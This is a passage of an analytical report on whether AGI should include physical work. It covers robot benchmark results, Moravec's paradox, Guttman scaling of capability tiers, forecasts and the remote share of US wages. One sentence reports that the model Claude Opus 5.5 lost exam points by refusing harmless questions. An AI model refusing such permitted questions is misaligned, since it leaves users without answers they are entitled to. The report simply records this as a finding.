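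The most informative test involved an air fryer. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of cooking with one, and only two of its own recordings were even close, both of a robot closing an air fryer. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when asked to load a sweet potato, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company trained the planning model on the person's instructions, and the robot could then do the task by itself.

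π0.7 combined skills in a new way, which earlier robot models had hardly managed. But it only partly succeeded with an unfamiliar appliance, and it needed coaching to work out how to use it, which is central to the coffee test. To make coffee in a stranger's house, a robot has to work out an unfamiliar machine while also coping with an unfamiliar home, as Figure's robots did when they carried out familiar chores.

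On Wang and Sun's scale, π0.7 has moved toward level 3 in generalization. It still can't hear or speak, so it doesn't meet that level's requirement for a full range of senses.

Academic tests also show how much a robot's success depends on its familiarity with the task. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested the older π0.5 on tasks from its training, and its success rate ranged from 100% at taking meat off a grill to 0% at fitting an object onto a square peg. It averaged 24% on tasks it hadn't seen. *In-Context VLA* (2026) compared models on a simulated benchmark in which robots move objects between surfaces and containers, and the best model averaged 59.5% over 24 tasks.

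### Factories, laundries and roads

Robots succeed more often at repetitive work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which the company says can control any type of robot (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid from Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved a lot after a few weeks of extra training and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

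DeepMind didn't publish the number of trials, how long they took or how the robot's pace compared with the line's. If a success means one bracket rather than a whole set, a set of ten would be completely right only about two times in three.

DeepMind's laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks, with very mixed results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports, for example, that compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The headline improvement of 30% to 100% is relative, so it doesn't show how reliable the robot is. A doubling could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%. The speed gains of 20% to 30% are also relative to the earlier model, not to people.

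A robot that follows instructions also has to refuse harmful ones. Alongside the model, DeepMind published a safety test containing hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier planning model, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

Some robots already do paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, ran a robot at a commercial laundry with 92% autonomy and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. If the laundry figure means 92% of working time, a person had to help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

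Robots need more than an explanation to learn a job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One customer needed four days of this before its robot could smooth the edges of small metal parts. That's quick for robotics, but a new employee could learn the job in an afternoon, and a system at the physical tier should be able to as well.

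Driverless taxis are the most successful robots most people have seen. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. A MIRI author wrote in 2013 that a researcher from the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as proof of AGI, because it acts by itself, at speed, in a complicated and uncertain world. Google made its cars work with what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in high precision beforehand.

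Driving is also easier than housework in that the robot succeeds by not touching anything. A taxi that drove better than any person would still do only one kind of work, so it would be at level 1 or 2 on Wang and Sun's scale. Automated driving shows that machines can act safely in the physical world, but it is little evidence of how close they are to the physical tier.

### Whether Moravec's paradox still holds

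The broad pattern behind Moravec's paradox still holds. In late 2026, the best agents complete 98% of short office tasks in a browser, while Figure's robots succeed 56% of the time at three chores that most ten-year-olds could do.

Moravec's argument is a worse guide to which physical tasks are difficult. He stressed perception and mobility, and both have improved a lot in robots. Humanoids can now walk around a cluttered room they have never seen and find the toys. Robots still lack reliable hands, especially for soft or slippery things, and the ability to cope with variety. The gap between 96% in a car factory and 56% in people's homes probably has more to do with how much the surroundings change than with how long ago humans evolved the skill.

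Robots can also fail at chores that require counting to three, which is trivial for a computer. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested real robots under conditions that differed from their training data, and the robots succeeded 23% to 34% of the time overall. In one set of trials, they put bread on a plate in 12 of 15 attempts and folded a towel in 11 of 15. But they failed all 15 attempts to apply pepper a given number of times and all 15 attempts to put a given number of blocks in a box. The model probably had no good record of what it had already done, which suggests a weakness in memory rather than in movement.

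### Staged demonstrations

A company video usually shows one successful attempt, often in a room where the robot has practiced. For example, eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* describes a robot running Helix 02 as it cleans up a living room. The demo is good evidence about the robot's dexterity and balance, but not about its generality. When Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, it noted that developers often collected training data in the same scene they used for the demonstration.

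A video also leaves out the failures. Footage of any of the 237 successes in Figure's 30 homes would make the robot look flawless. Even the version that succeeded 9% of the time would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one successful video in 25 attempts.

Viewers therefore need to know how many attempts the company made, whether the robot had trained in that room, whether the video is sped up and what the people nearby were doing. In one of Figure's videos, a person hands the robot the basket. Physical Intelligence labels its video of an autonomous wheel loader as running at double speed and says no operator was inside the machine, which does not rule out supervision from elsewhere.

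### Remote operators and poor hardware

When a person fully controls a robot remotely, the person does the seeing, planning and steering, so the robot's performance is not evidence of AI. Partial help is harder to judge. Waymo's remote staff can advise a stuck car, but the car does the driving. The person who coached π0.7 through the air fryer task did the planning, while the model controlled the arms. A fair report of such results would state what the person did and how often.

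Remote control also helps show whether a robot's failure comes from its software or its hardware. If a skilled operator can do the task through the same robot and the model can't, the software is at fault. If both fail, the problem may be the hardware.

Physical Intelligence had its model π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had imprecise grippers. The company had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. The model succeeded as often as expert operators who were using the arms for this task for the first time. The operators' 375 hours of experience were mostly with other robots, so they would presumably have improved with practice.

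A robot belongs in the physical tier if it can get the work done. One with an excellent controller but clumsy grippers doesn't qualify, because it still drops the glass. Better hands might be all it needs, whereas a robot that has perfect hands but can't operate an air fryer would need better software.

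## Whether each tier depends on the one before

Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it, but AI systems may not learn to converse, use a computer and control a robot in that order. For example, the software that drives a Waymo taxi can take passengers across a city without being able to hold a conversation.

### How to test for an ordered scale

Psychologists call a set of tests a Guttman scale if everyone who passes a harder test also passes all the easier ones. *A Note on the Eigensystem of the Covariance Matrix* gives an example with five test items. Right and wrong answers can combine in 32 ways, but only six fit the scale: none right, the easiest right, the two easiest right, and so on. With three tiers and one test for each, four of the eight possible patterns fit.

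Real data rarely fit perfectly, so researchers count the exceptions. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − *e*/*n*, where *n* is the number of results and *e* is the smallest number you would have to change to make every row fit. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills*, which looked for a fixed sequence of social skills in young children, required a coefficient of at least 0.90. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* used the same method to rank the ways primates handle objects.

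The table below uses five AI systems to check whether each tier depends on the one before. No system has passed all of the computer or physical tier, so each column reports a narrow test of something its tier adds.

| System | Five-minute text Turing test | Most short office tasks | A paid physical job | Changes needed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| GPT-4.5, text only | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
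| GPT-6 Astra | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| Waymo's driving software | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| π0.6 in a laundry | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |

Some of these results are debatable. Astra's pass in conversation is an inference from earlier GPT models, and π0.6 had some human help.

Two changes in 15 results give a coefficient of 0.87, which is just too low. Without the laundry robot, it would be one change in 12, or 0.92, and the scale would pass. Adding a few more chatbots would raise the coefficient further. The order of the tiers is also uncertain, because the five systems would still need only two changes if the physical job came first, then conversation, then office work. A serious test would need many more systems, chosen without knowing how they would score.

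### Logical order, difficulty and arrival

A scale can be orderly for different reasons. MacCoun (2013), in *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, points out that some scales are ordered by rule. For example, people with a doctorate nearly always have a bachelor's degree because universities require one. Other scales reflect a chain of causes. For example, everyone with AIDS has HIV, and everyone with HIV was exposed to it earlier.

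The definition stipulates the order of the tiers. A silent robot that did all the housework would fail the physical tier because the definition also requires conversation, but its failure would not be evidence that robots need language.

There is also some evidence of a causal link. RT-2 and π0.7 were both developed from vision-language models, so progress in language and vision helped produce today's general-purpose robots. But this link is between the methods used to build these systems, and other methods may work too. AI as Normal Technology notes that Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. That was long before any chatbot could hold a convincing conversation.

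The tiers' order of difficulty doesn't show whether each depends on the one before. That order is based on how many systems pass each test, so it can hold for a group without holding for each member. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills* notes that even if more children pass task A than task B, some may pass only B. Similarly, conversation could be the easiest tier for AI systems in general while some robots pass a later tier without passing conversation.

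So far, at least broad abilities have arrived in the order of the tiers. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the popular version of the Turing test "whooshing by". Agents later mastered short office tasks, and robots still fail at many household chores.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) builds on Moravec's evolutionary explanation to give a reason to expect this order. Erdil expects AI to take over a task sooner if evolution did little to optimize humans for it, and if developers can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He therefore predicts that the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering will be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery.

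The prediction about mathematics has held up well. But in Erdil's account, plumbing doesn't depend on mathematics. If somebody found a cheap source of robot data, robots could catch up quickly.

### Proving theorems and counting mugs

A single system's abilities can also be very uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, among recent advances at the limits of AI's abilities. Yet the same models can fail at tasks people find simple. One exam question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

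The exam has 544 questions, 316 of them with images. Researchers at Google first wrote questions that people would find simple and familiar, and that would make a model's failure look absurd. They kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. For each question they then wrote a family of variants that changed details such as names or layout but kept the same logic. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped the whole family if more than one person got the original wrong. After further checks and cuts, 136 families of four questions remained.

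Eighteen models answered each question six times, also without tools. The single-try score is the percentage of correct answers. For the consistency score, a model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the probability that four of the six answers, chosen at random, are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4). For five correct answers, that is 5/15, or one in three. The family's score is the product of the probabilities for its four questions. If the model makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers, its single-try score is 96% but its consistency score is only 33%.

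| Model | Single try | Consistency | Consistency, math and algorithms | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% for consistency. Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it refused some harmless questions.

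Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Images appear in 58% of the questions, which partly explains that share. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

An earlier test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), produced a far bigger gap. Its tasks include counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may now be smaller.

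The results of Humanity's First Exam are less bad for the models than they sound. People answering the original questions once got 90.8% right, so the best models were more accurate on a single try than a typical person. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers per family, so there is no human consistency score to compare with. The researchers also looked for questions that models fail and removed those that people fail. This is close to the habit Narayanan blames for Moravec's paradox, and it means the exam can't show how often models fail at everyday tasks.

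It does show that a model can do very hard things and still fail easy ones. Even a small change to a question can affect whether models get it right. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions drew only 11 wrong answers out of 324. If closely related questions don't form an orderly scale, whole tiers probably don't either.

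### From remote work to robots

Some forecasters expect the gap between the computer tier and the physical tier to be short. They argue that once AI can do most knowledge work, capable robots will follow within a few years. The argument has four premises:

1. People already fly drones and control robots from a distance. An AI that can do all remote work could do these things too, using hardware that already exists.
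2. It could write control software for machines that nobody has automated yet.
3. It could speed up robotics research by designing better hands, improving simulators and working out why robots fail.
4. Robots that did ordinary work would be so valuable that investors would pay for factories to build them.

The first premise is almost true by definition, since a person can operate a robot over the internet from a computer. The main way to reject it is to restrict "remote work" to jobs like programming and accounting, which don't need quick reactions. A system could do all those jobs well and still be poor at steering a robot's gripper.

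Recent experiments support the premise. *VIA* (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a visual interface for operating robots, without changing the models or training them on the tasks. These included six simulated tabletop tasks and five with real mobile robots. OpenAI's agent succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody improved the agents' robotics between those runs, so better general models seem to have been enough to raise the success rate.

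The agent in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) takes a written procedure for one object and adapts it to others by writing new code, without further training. This weakens the usual objection that robot data are scarce. In *VIA*, a short list of example positions in plain text raised one agent's success rate on the simulated tasks from 62% to 76%.

This is a good reply for tasks that a robot can do as a series of deliberate steps, but a weaker one for tasks that depend on touch or fast reactions. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which used GPT-6 Astra to control robots directly on 12 sets of manipulation tasks, found that the model reliably identified the right objects and could recover from some failures, but had trouble with grasping and alignment. Large models may also be too slow to adjust a robot's grip when a glass starts to slip, although they could leave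 fast movements to a smaller network, as already happens in some robots.

Supporters of the argument reply that hands don't have to be perfect. People with split-hook prostheses, which have almost no sense of touch, can farm and weld. A clever controller might similarly make up for a crude gripper. That seems plausible for many tasks, though a person with a prosthesis still has a lifetime's experience of handling objects.

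### Writing the control software

*Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known evidence for the second premise. Eight Anthropic researchers who were not robotics experts split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it.

Anthropic later let Claude Opus 4.7 work alone. According to AI Beat (2026), it finished four tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used an earlier Claude model and 361 minutes for the team with no AI. The comparison leaves out the hardest task because it includes only tasks that everyone completed.

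That task was fetching the ball. Claude could move the dog behind the ball, but it couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. Anthropic reports that a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the fetch, and thinks Claude very likely could too with more time and better supporting software. Benzinga quotes the company as answering "Far from it" to the question of whether language models had solved robotics.

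Earlier models struggled to write robot code because they were bad at spatial reasoning. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes today's best models as strong at it, and mentions an agent that used the camera on a second robot arm to get a wider view. Kelly and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution, since misjudged positions and directions were the largest source of wrong answers in their exam.

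Part of an agent's success can also come from code that people wrote earlier. *CaP-X* (2026) compared programs written by 12 models with expert solutions, and varied how much ready-made code the models could use. A ready-made command might pick up a cube in one step. Models without it had to program each part of the movement. More ready-made code helped small models most, so strong models may need less of it.

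### Slow trials and new factories

The objection to the third premise is that robots have to be tested in the real world, where an hour-long chore takes an hour. AI can speed up only the rest of the research. If physical trials take a fraction *s* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the project's speed if trials take half the project's time, or multiply it by five if they take a fifth.

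Developers can get around part of this by running many trials at once. A thousand robot arms, each trying a grasp every ten seconds, would make 360,000 attempts an hour. Simulations can be faster still, and AI could help make them more realistic, especially for things that bend or slip. But some trials can't be shortened this way. Testing whether a robot's hand lasts for a year takes most of a year, unless somebody finds a good way to wear it out faster.

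This objection implies a delay but doesn't refute the argument. The length of the delay depends on how much of robotics research is physical testing. There don't seem to be good measurements of that, so "a few years" is a guess.

The main objection to the fourth premise is that manufacturing enough robots would take time. A company that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled its output every year would need almost seven years to reach a million a year. Supporters reply that carmakers already produce complicated machines in much larger numbers, and that revenue from the first useful robots would pay for more factories. AI could also guide human workers through unfamiliar physical tasks while robots were scarce.

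One robot that could do ordinary physical work in any home would show that a system had reached the physical tier, but changing how most people work would require manufacturing millions of them. Forecasters who predict that capable robots will arrive "within a few years" should specify which of these they mean.

The argument makes a fairly short gap plausible. *VIA* is the strongest new evidence, because its results improved so much as the underlying models got better. But all four premises assume an AI that can do essentially all remote work. Current agents still fail many long computer tasks, and a system that could do them might also be much better at learning to use a robot.

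### Reading the tiers as stages

SAE International dealt with a similar problem when it defined its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. It wrote in *Automated Driving* (2014) that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction", although people often read them as steps toward a fully driverless car. Its later standard, SAE International (2021), calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements and a higher number isn't necessarily better.

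Airport shuttles have run for decades at level 4, with no human driver ready to take over, because they stay on enclosed tracks. A level 3 car on an open road in bad weather needs much more advanced technology, even though a person must be ready to take control. The standard therefore requires both a system's level and a description of where it can drive.

The tiers of AGI are stages only in a limited sense. A system that has reached the whole physical tier has, by definition, reached the other two. The tiers also roughly match the order in which broad abilities have arrived so far. But it doesn't follow that a system with some ability at one tier has every ability below it, or that robotics can't advance until the computer use tier is complete.

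A single level also hides which tests a system passed, unless the tests form a perfect Guttman scale, where you can work that out from the number passed. Ten pass/fail tests have 1,024 possible patterns of results, but only 11 are possible on such a scale. When abilities are uneven, a profile of them is therefore more useful than a level. An employer who wants an agent to read gauges from photographs needs its score on reading images, and it helps little to know that the agent can prove theorems.

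## Whether AGI should include physical work

On July 4, 2026, machine learning researchers Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun disagreed on the social network X about how far AI had come. Wilson, of New York University, was talking about problems that a person could solve on paper. LeCun (2026), a pioneer of neural networks, replied that the G in AGI "is nonsense" and that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, no household robots that could do what a ten-year-old does when first asked, and no robots "nearly as smart as a house cat".

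Wilson and LeCun could both be right, because they were judging AI on different ranges of tasks. Wilson's problems need only words and symbols, while nearly all of LeCun's examples need a body. A new proof of a famous theorem would therefore support Wilson's view without being evidence against LeCun's.

LeCun's examples also involve more than the range of tasks a system can do. He wanted a car that learns to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does. A car that could drive anywhere after a billion miles of training would not meet that standard. A robot as smart as a cat, another of his examples, would still be unable to help with laundry.

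LeCun wasn't asking for a wider definition of AGI, either. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human intelligence isn't general. On this view, evolution specialized people for surviving in the physical world, and Magnus Carlsen is brilliant at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that the amazing thing is that humans could invent chess at all.

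Goldfeder and colleagues complain that Hassabis's phrase "cognitive tasks" seems to leave out physical ones like locomotion. But adding locomotion wouldn't satisfy them, because the definition would still be a list of human abilities. Anyone who does take human abilities as the standard has to decide whether the physical ones count.

### Stephen Hawking and the radio alien

A common argument for leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI is that people who lose the ability to move don't become less intelligent, and machines should be held to the same standard as people. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues give the examples of the physicist Stephen Hawking, an alien that communicates by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. They blame the demand for a body on "an anthropocentric bias".

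Two of those readers, Daniel Story and Will Conner, objected to this argument. Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by reference to humans, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien could be intelligent without meeting that definition. Conner objected that Hawking was nothing like a brain in a vat, since he had a body and pursued his own goals. As Conner understands it, people who insist on a body care mainly about feedback, because a general intelligence has to notice what its surroundings do and adapt.

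Conner's objection works well against a system that only answers questions, but less well against a computer-use agent. Such an agent gets feedback from an environment, though not a physical one, because it clicks, looks at the new screen and tries something else if the click missed. Story's objection is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues could say that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would need a reason that doesn't assume their conclusion.

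Even if the argument succeeds, it is about intelligence, not the ability to do a job. A plumber who becomes paralyzed is as intelligent as before but can no longer fix a sink. Hawking's case is a good reason not to require a body of everything we call intelligent, but it gives us no reason to expect a system without a body to do most of what people do for a living.

### Bad hands and bad controllers

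Another argument for leaving physical work out is that a definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on the quality of a robot's hardware. If a robot drops a glass because its fingers are too smooth, fingers with better grip will solve the problem without the AI having to learn anything.

The argument for excluding physical work from AGI assumes that robots fail because of their hardware, which is often false. Working out how hard to grip a wet glass takes computation, whether in a brain or a neural network. The robots that couldn't put a given number of blocks in a box had adequate grippers but probably lacked memory.

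A fairer test would compare the AI with a skilled person who operates the same robot remotely. The operator works at a computer, so this test arguably already belongs to the computer-use tier. Someone who excludes physical work from the definition only because of robot hardware should therefore still expect an AGI to be able to operate a robot.

### Karpathy's "major concession"

Early definitions of AGI often included physical work. Gubrud's AGI would have run mines and factories, and Minsky's machine would have greased cars. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, remembers AGI being defined at the company's founding as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human, and he has kept that definition. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that people begin by taking out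 "all the physical stuff", which he called "a pretty major concession".

Patel uses both scopes. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, he says the ultimate definition is a system that can do something like 98% of all jobs as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. For near-term debates he prefers 95% of white-collar work, because there is a clear path to that and robotics is slower. His reasoning illustrates Karpathy's concern that the narrower scope is popular partly because it is closer to being achieved.

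People don't have to keep using AGI in its old sense, which weakens the historical argument. That sense wasn't uniform anyway, since the early definition from Legg and Goertzel covered only cognitive tasks. But Karpathy's complaint doesn't depend on a uniform history. People who drop physical work from the definition tend to keep the word AGI and the expectations that the wider meaning created. That is a fair criticism of a company that promises to transform the whole economy when it means only desk work, but not of Patel, who says which scope he is using.

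### Whether understanding needs a body

Some researchers would require a body for a deeper reason. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list embodiment as one of four things that language models need to reach human-level general intelligence, along with causal reasoning, memory and "symbol grounding", meaning a connection between words and what they stand for. The argument goes roughly like this:

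1. A language model learns patterns in its data, such as which words tend to appear near "heavy".
2. To understand "heavy", it also has to connect the word with heavy things.
3. That connection comes from sensing and acting, for instance by trying to lift a suitcase.

Harnad gave a similar reason for preferring his robotic test to the pen-pal test. Mumuni and Mumuni go further and link embodiment to subjective experience, which they think would make an agent self-aware and help it recognize what others feel. That seems like a separate claim, since a welding robot has a body but presumably feels nothing.

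Recent results count against the third step. In the *VIA* experiments, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at robot tasks that nobody had trained it on. A model trained mostly on text and images can evidently learn enough about objects to move some of them. Defenders of embodiment can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the model learned indirectly from their experience. They can also point to how badly many models still judge positions and directions in pictures.

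Having a body may help a system learn to understand the world, but that doesn't tell us which tasks an AGI should be able to do. Developers could train a model on years of robot data and then use it only to answer email. And if understanding does require a body, systems without one will keep failing at desk jobs that require understanding, so the computer-use tier will exclude them even if its definition doesn't mention robots.

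The philosophical arguments give little reason to require physical work as a sign of intelligence. But people also use "AGI" to talk about how much human work machines could take over, which is a better reason to include physical work.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in a 2005 paper that Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. The test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

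Nilsson later softened the requirement. According to MIRI, he decided that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone has done so. This was partly because many jobs, such as making buggy whips, disappear for other reasons. MIRI's author suggests drawing up an official list of jobs and setting an exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American truck driver's license.

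No single person could pass all those exams. The MIRI author admits that this is a bit unfair, but expects that an AGI could train itself in each skill much faster than a person can. Nilsson had expected some colleagues to call the employment test far too difficult. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. But humans do them only collectively, so the test compares one system with a whole workforce, as do the most demanding versions of the computer tier.

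Nilsson took 22 sample jobs from a public job bank, which this report roughly sorts into three groups of similar size.

| What the job mainly needs | Jobs on Nilsson's list |
|---|---|
| A computer (8) | Meeting planner, financial examiner, programmer, procurement and sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer, marriage and family counselor |
| Someone to be there (6) | Receptionist, library assistant, lodging manager, tour guide, security guard, retail salesperson |
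| Physical skill (8) | Housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler, hand packer |

The middle group matters because people often treat "not remote" and "physical" as the same thing. A system at the computer tier might take over part of that group if employers rearranged the work, as when a hotel replaces its receptionist with a screen or a shop installs self-checkouts. That kind of rearrangement would not let the system take over physical tasks such as washing dishes.

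### "Most economically valuable work"

Nilsson's test produces a fraction and sets no threshold for AGI. OpenAI's charter does set one, requiring AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs, wages or tasks, and it doesn't exclude physical work.

Goldfeder and colleagues think the definition is impossible to assess because testers would have to check performance on an ever-growing set of tasks. But one can still estimate whether the computer tier is big enough to qualify.

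The usual starting point is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a study from the first months of the Covid pandemic. Dingel and Neiman used surveys about what each occupation involves, such as working outdoors or operating vehicles, to decide which ones people could do from home, then added up how many Americans work in those occupations. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs account for 46% of wages. The remote jobs therefore pay about 45% more on average than the others.

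In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to classify individual tasks, and it labeled about 34% as ones people could perform remotely. This is a little odd, because many hands-on jobs include some paperwork, so the remote share of tasks should be higher than Dingel and Neiman's share of fully remote jobs. GPT-4o probably applied a stricter standard than they did, or used a different way of counting.

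| What to count | Within the computer tier | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs | 37% | 63% |
| US wages | 46% | 54% |
| Tasks | about 34% | about 66% |
| The economy, by Karpathy's guess | 10–20% | 80–90% |

Karpathy guessed that knowledge work was worth a few trillion dollars in the US alone. He said that he didn't know the numbers, and his guess looks too low.

All of these shares are below half, so if "work" includes physical work, a system that did every remote job better than any human would still not be AGI under OpenAI's charter. The numbers don't fit Mitchell's reading, in which "most" is meant to exclude physical jobs, because the excluded jobs would be the majority.

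Measured by wages, the system would fall short by 4 percentage points, or about 7% of the pay in all the remaining jobs. Replacing some drivers and warehouse workers might be enough to close that gap. Measured by number of jobs, it would fall short by 13 points, or about a fifth of the remaining jobs. The gap is smaller by wages because better-paid work is more likely to be remote.

OpenAI may care less about this threshold than it used to. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

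### How firm the numbers are

Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of US jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. The share is lower in poorer countries. The charter compares AI with "humans" rather than Americans, so the computer tier falls even further short of "most" work when measured worldwide.

Newer data on remote work measure what employers offer rather than which work can be done remotely. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) had a language model read nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries and found that the share offering at least one remote day a week rose between 2019 and 2026. A job with one remote day may need a person on site for the other four, and many employers want people in the office for work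 they could do anywhere.

A reader of the blog Second Thoughts put industries that depend heavily on physical labor at more than a quarter of US GDP. That share is much lower than the 54% of wages outside the computer tier, but the figures don't conflict. Industries that are less physical than construction also employ many people who can't work from home, such as most hospital nurses.

Counting tasks has its own problem, because it credits an AI with parts of jobs that it can't do in full. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a checklist of tasks. If AI writes a nurse's notes, the hospital still needs the nurse. Karpathy gave the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace them, and computer vision did become very good at reading scans, but the number of radiologists has grown because the job also involves patients and much else.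 Karpathy considers call centers far easier to automate, but even there he expects AI to start with about 80% of the volume while people handle the rest and supervise.

### What full automation of desk work would add

A tier that covers 46% of wages might add more or less than 46% to output. CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, by Dingel and Neiman, cautions that remote and in-person jobs probably complement each other. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little until someone constructs the building.

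A standard economic model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI makes remote work free and unlimited while the amount of other work stays the same. Let *s* be the remote share of wages, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other. If σ is below 1, output can grow at most by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

With *s* = 0.46, the limit is about 1.9 times today's output if σ = 0.5 and nearly 12 times if σ = 0.8. There is no limit if σ is 1 or more. If the two kinds of work had to be used in fixed proportions, σ would be zero and free desk work would add nothing to output. The calculation leaves out machinery, land and office workers who retrain as electricians.

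Barnett's more detailed estimates cover a similar range. In his most conservative scenario, the economy doubles. He considers growth of more than tenfold more likely, because he thinks the elasticity is high. Both scenarios assume that AI can do all remote work, which current agents can't. His estimates are good evidence that the computer tier is large enough to matter. It still differs from the physical tier, because the limit in the formula exists only while physical work needs people.

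## What forecasts say about each tier

In 2026, forecasters put AGI and similar milestones anywhere from 2027 to the 2070s. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they are often forecasting different things as well. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns people who expect powerful AI within a few years that changing the definition "can easily double or triple" their median forecast. (The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

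### Metaculus's two questions

The best-known AGI forecasts come from Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from the public into a community forecast. It has two questions about AGI, each with detailed resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine the answer.

The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), comes from a user called Anthony. To settle it, a single system has to:

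- pass a short Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize
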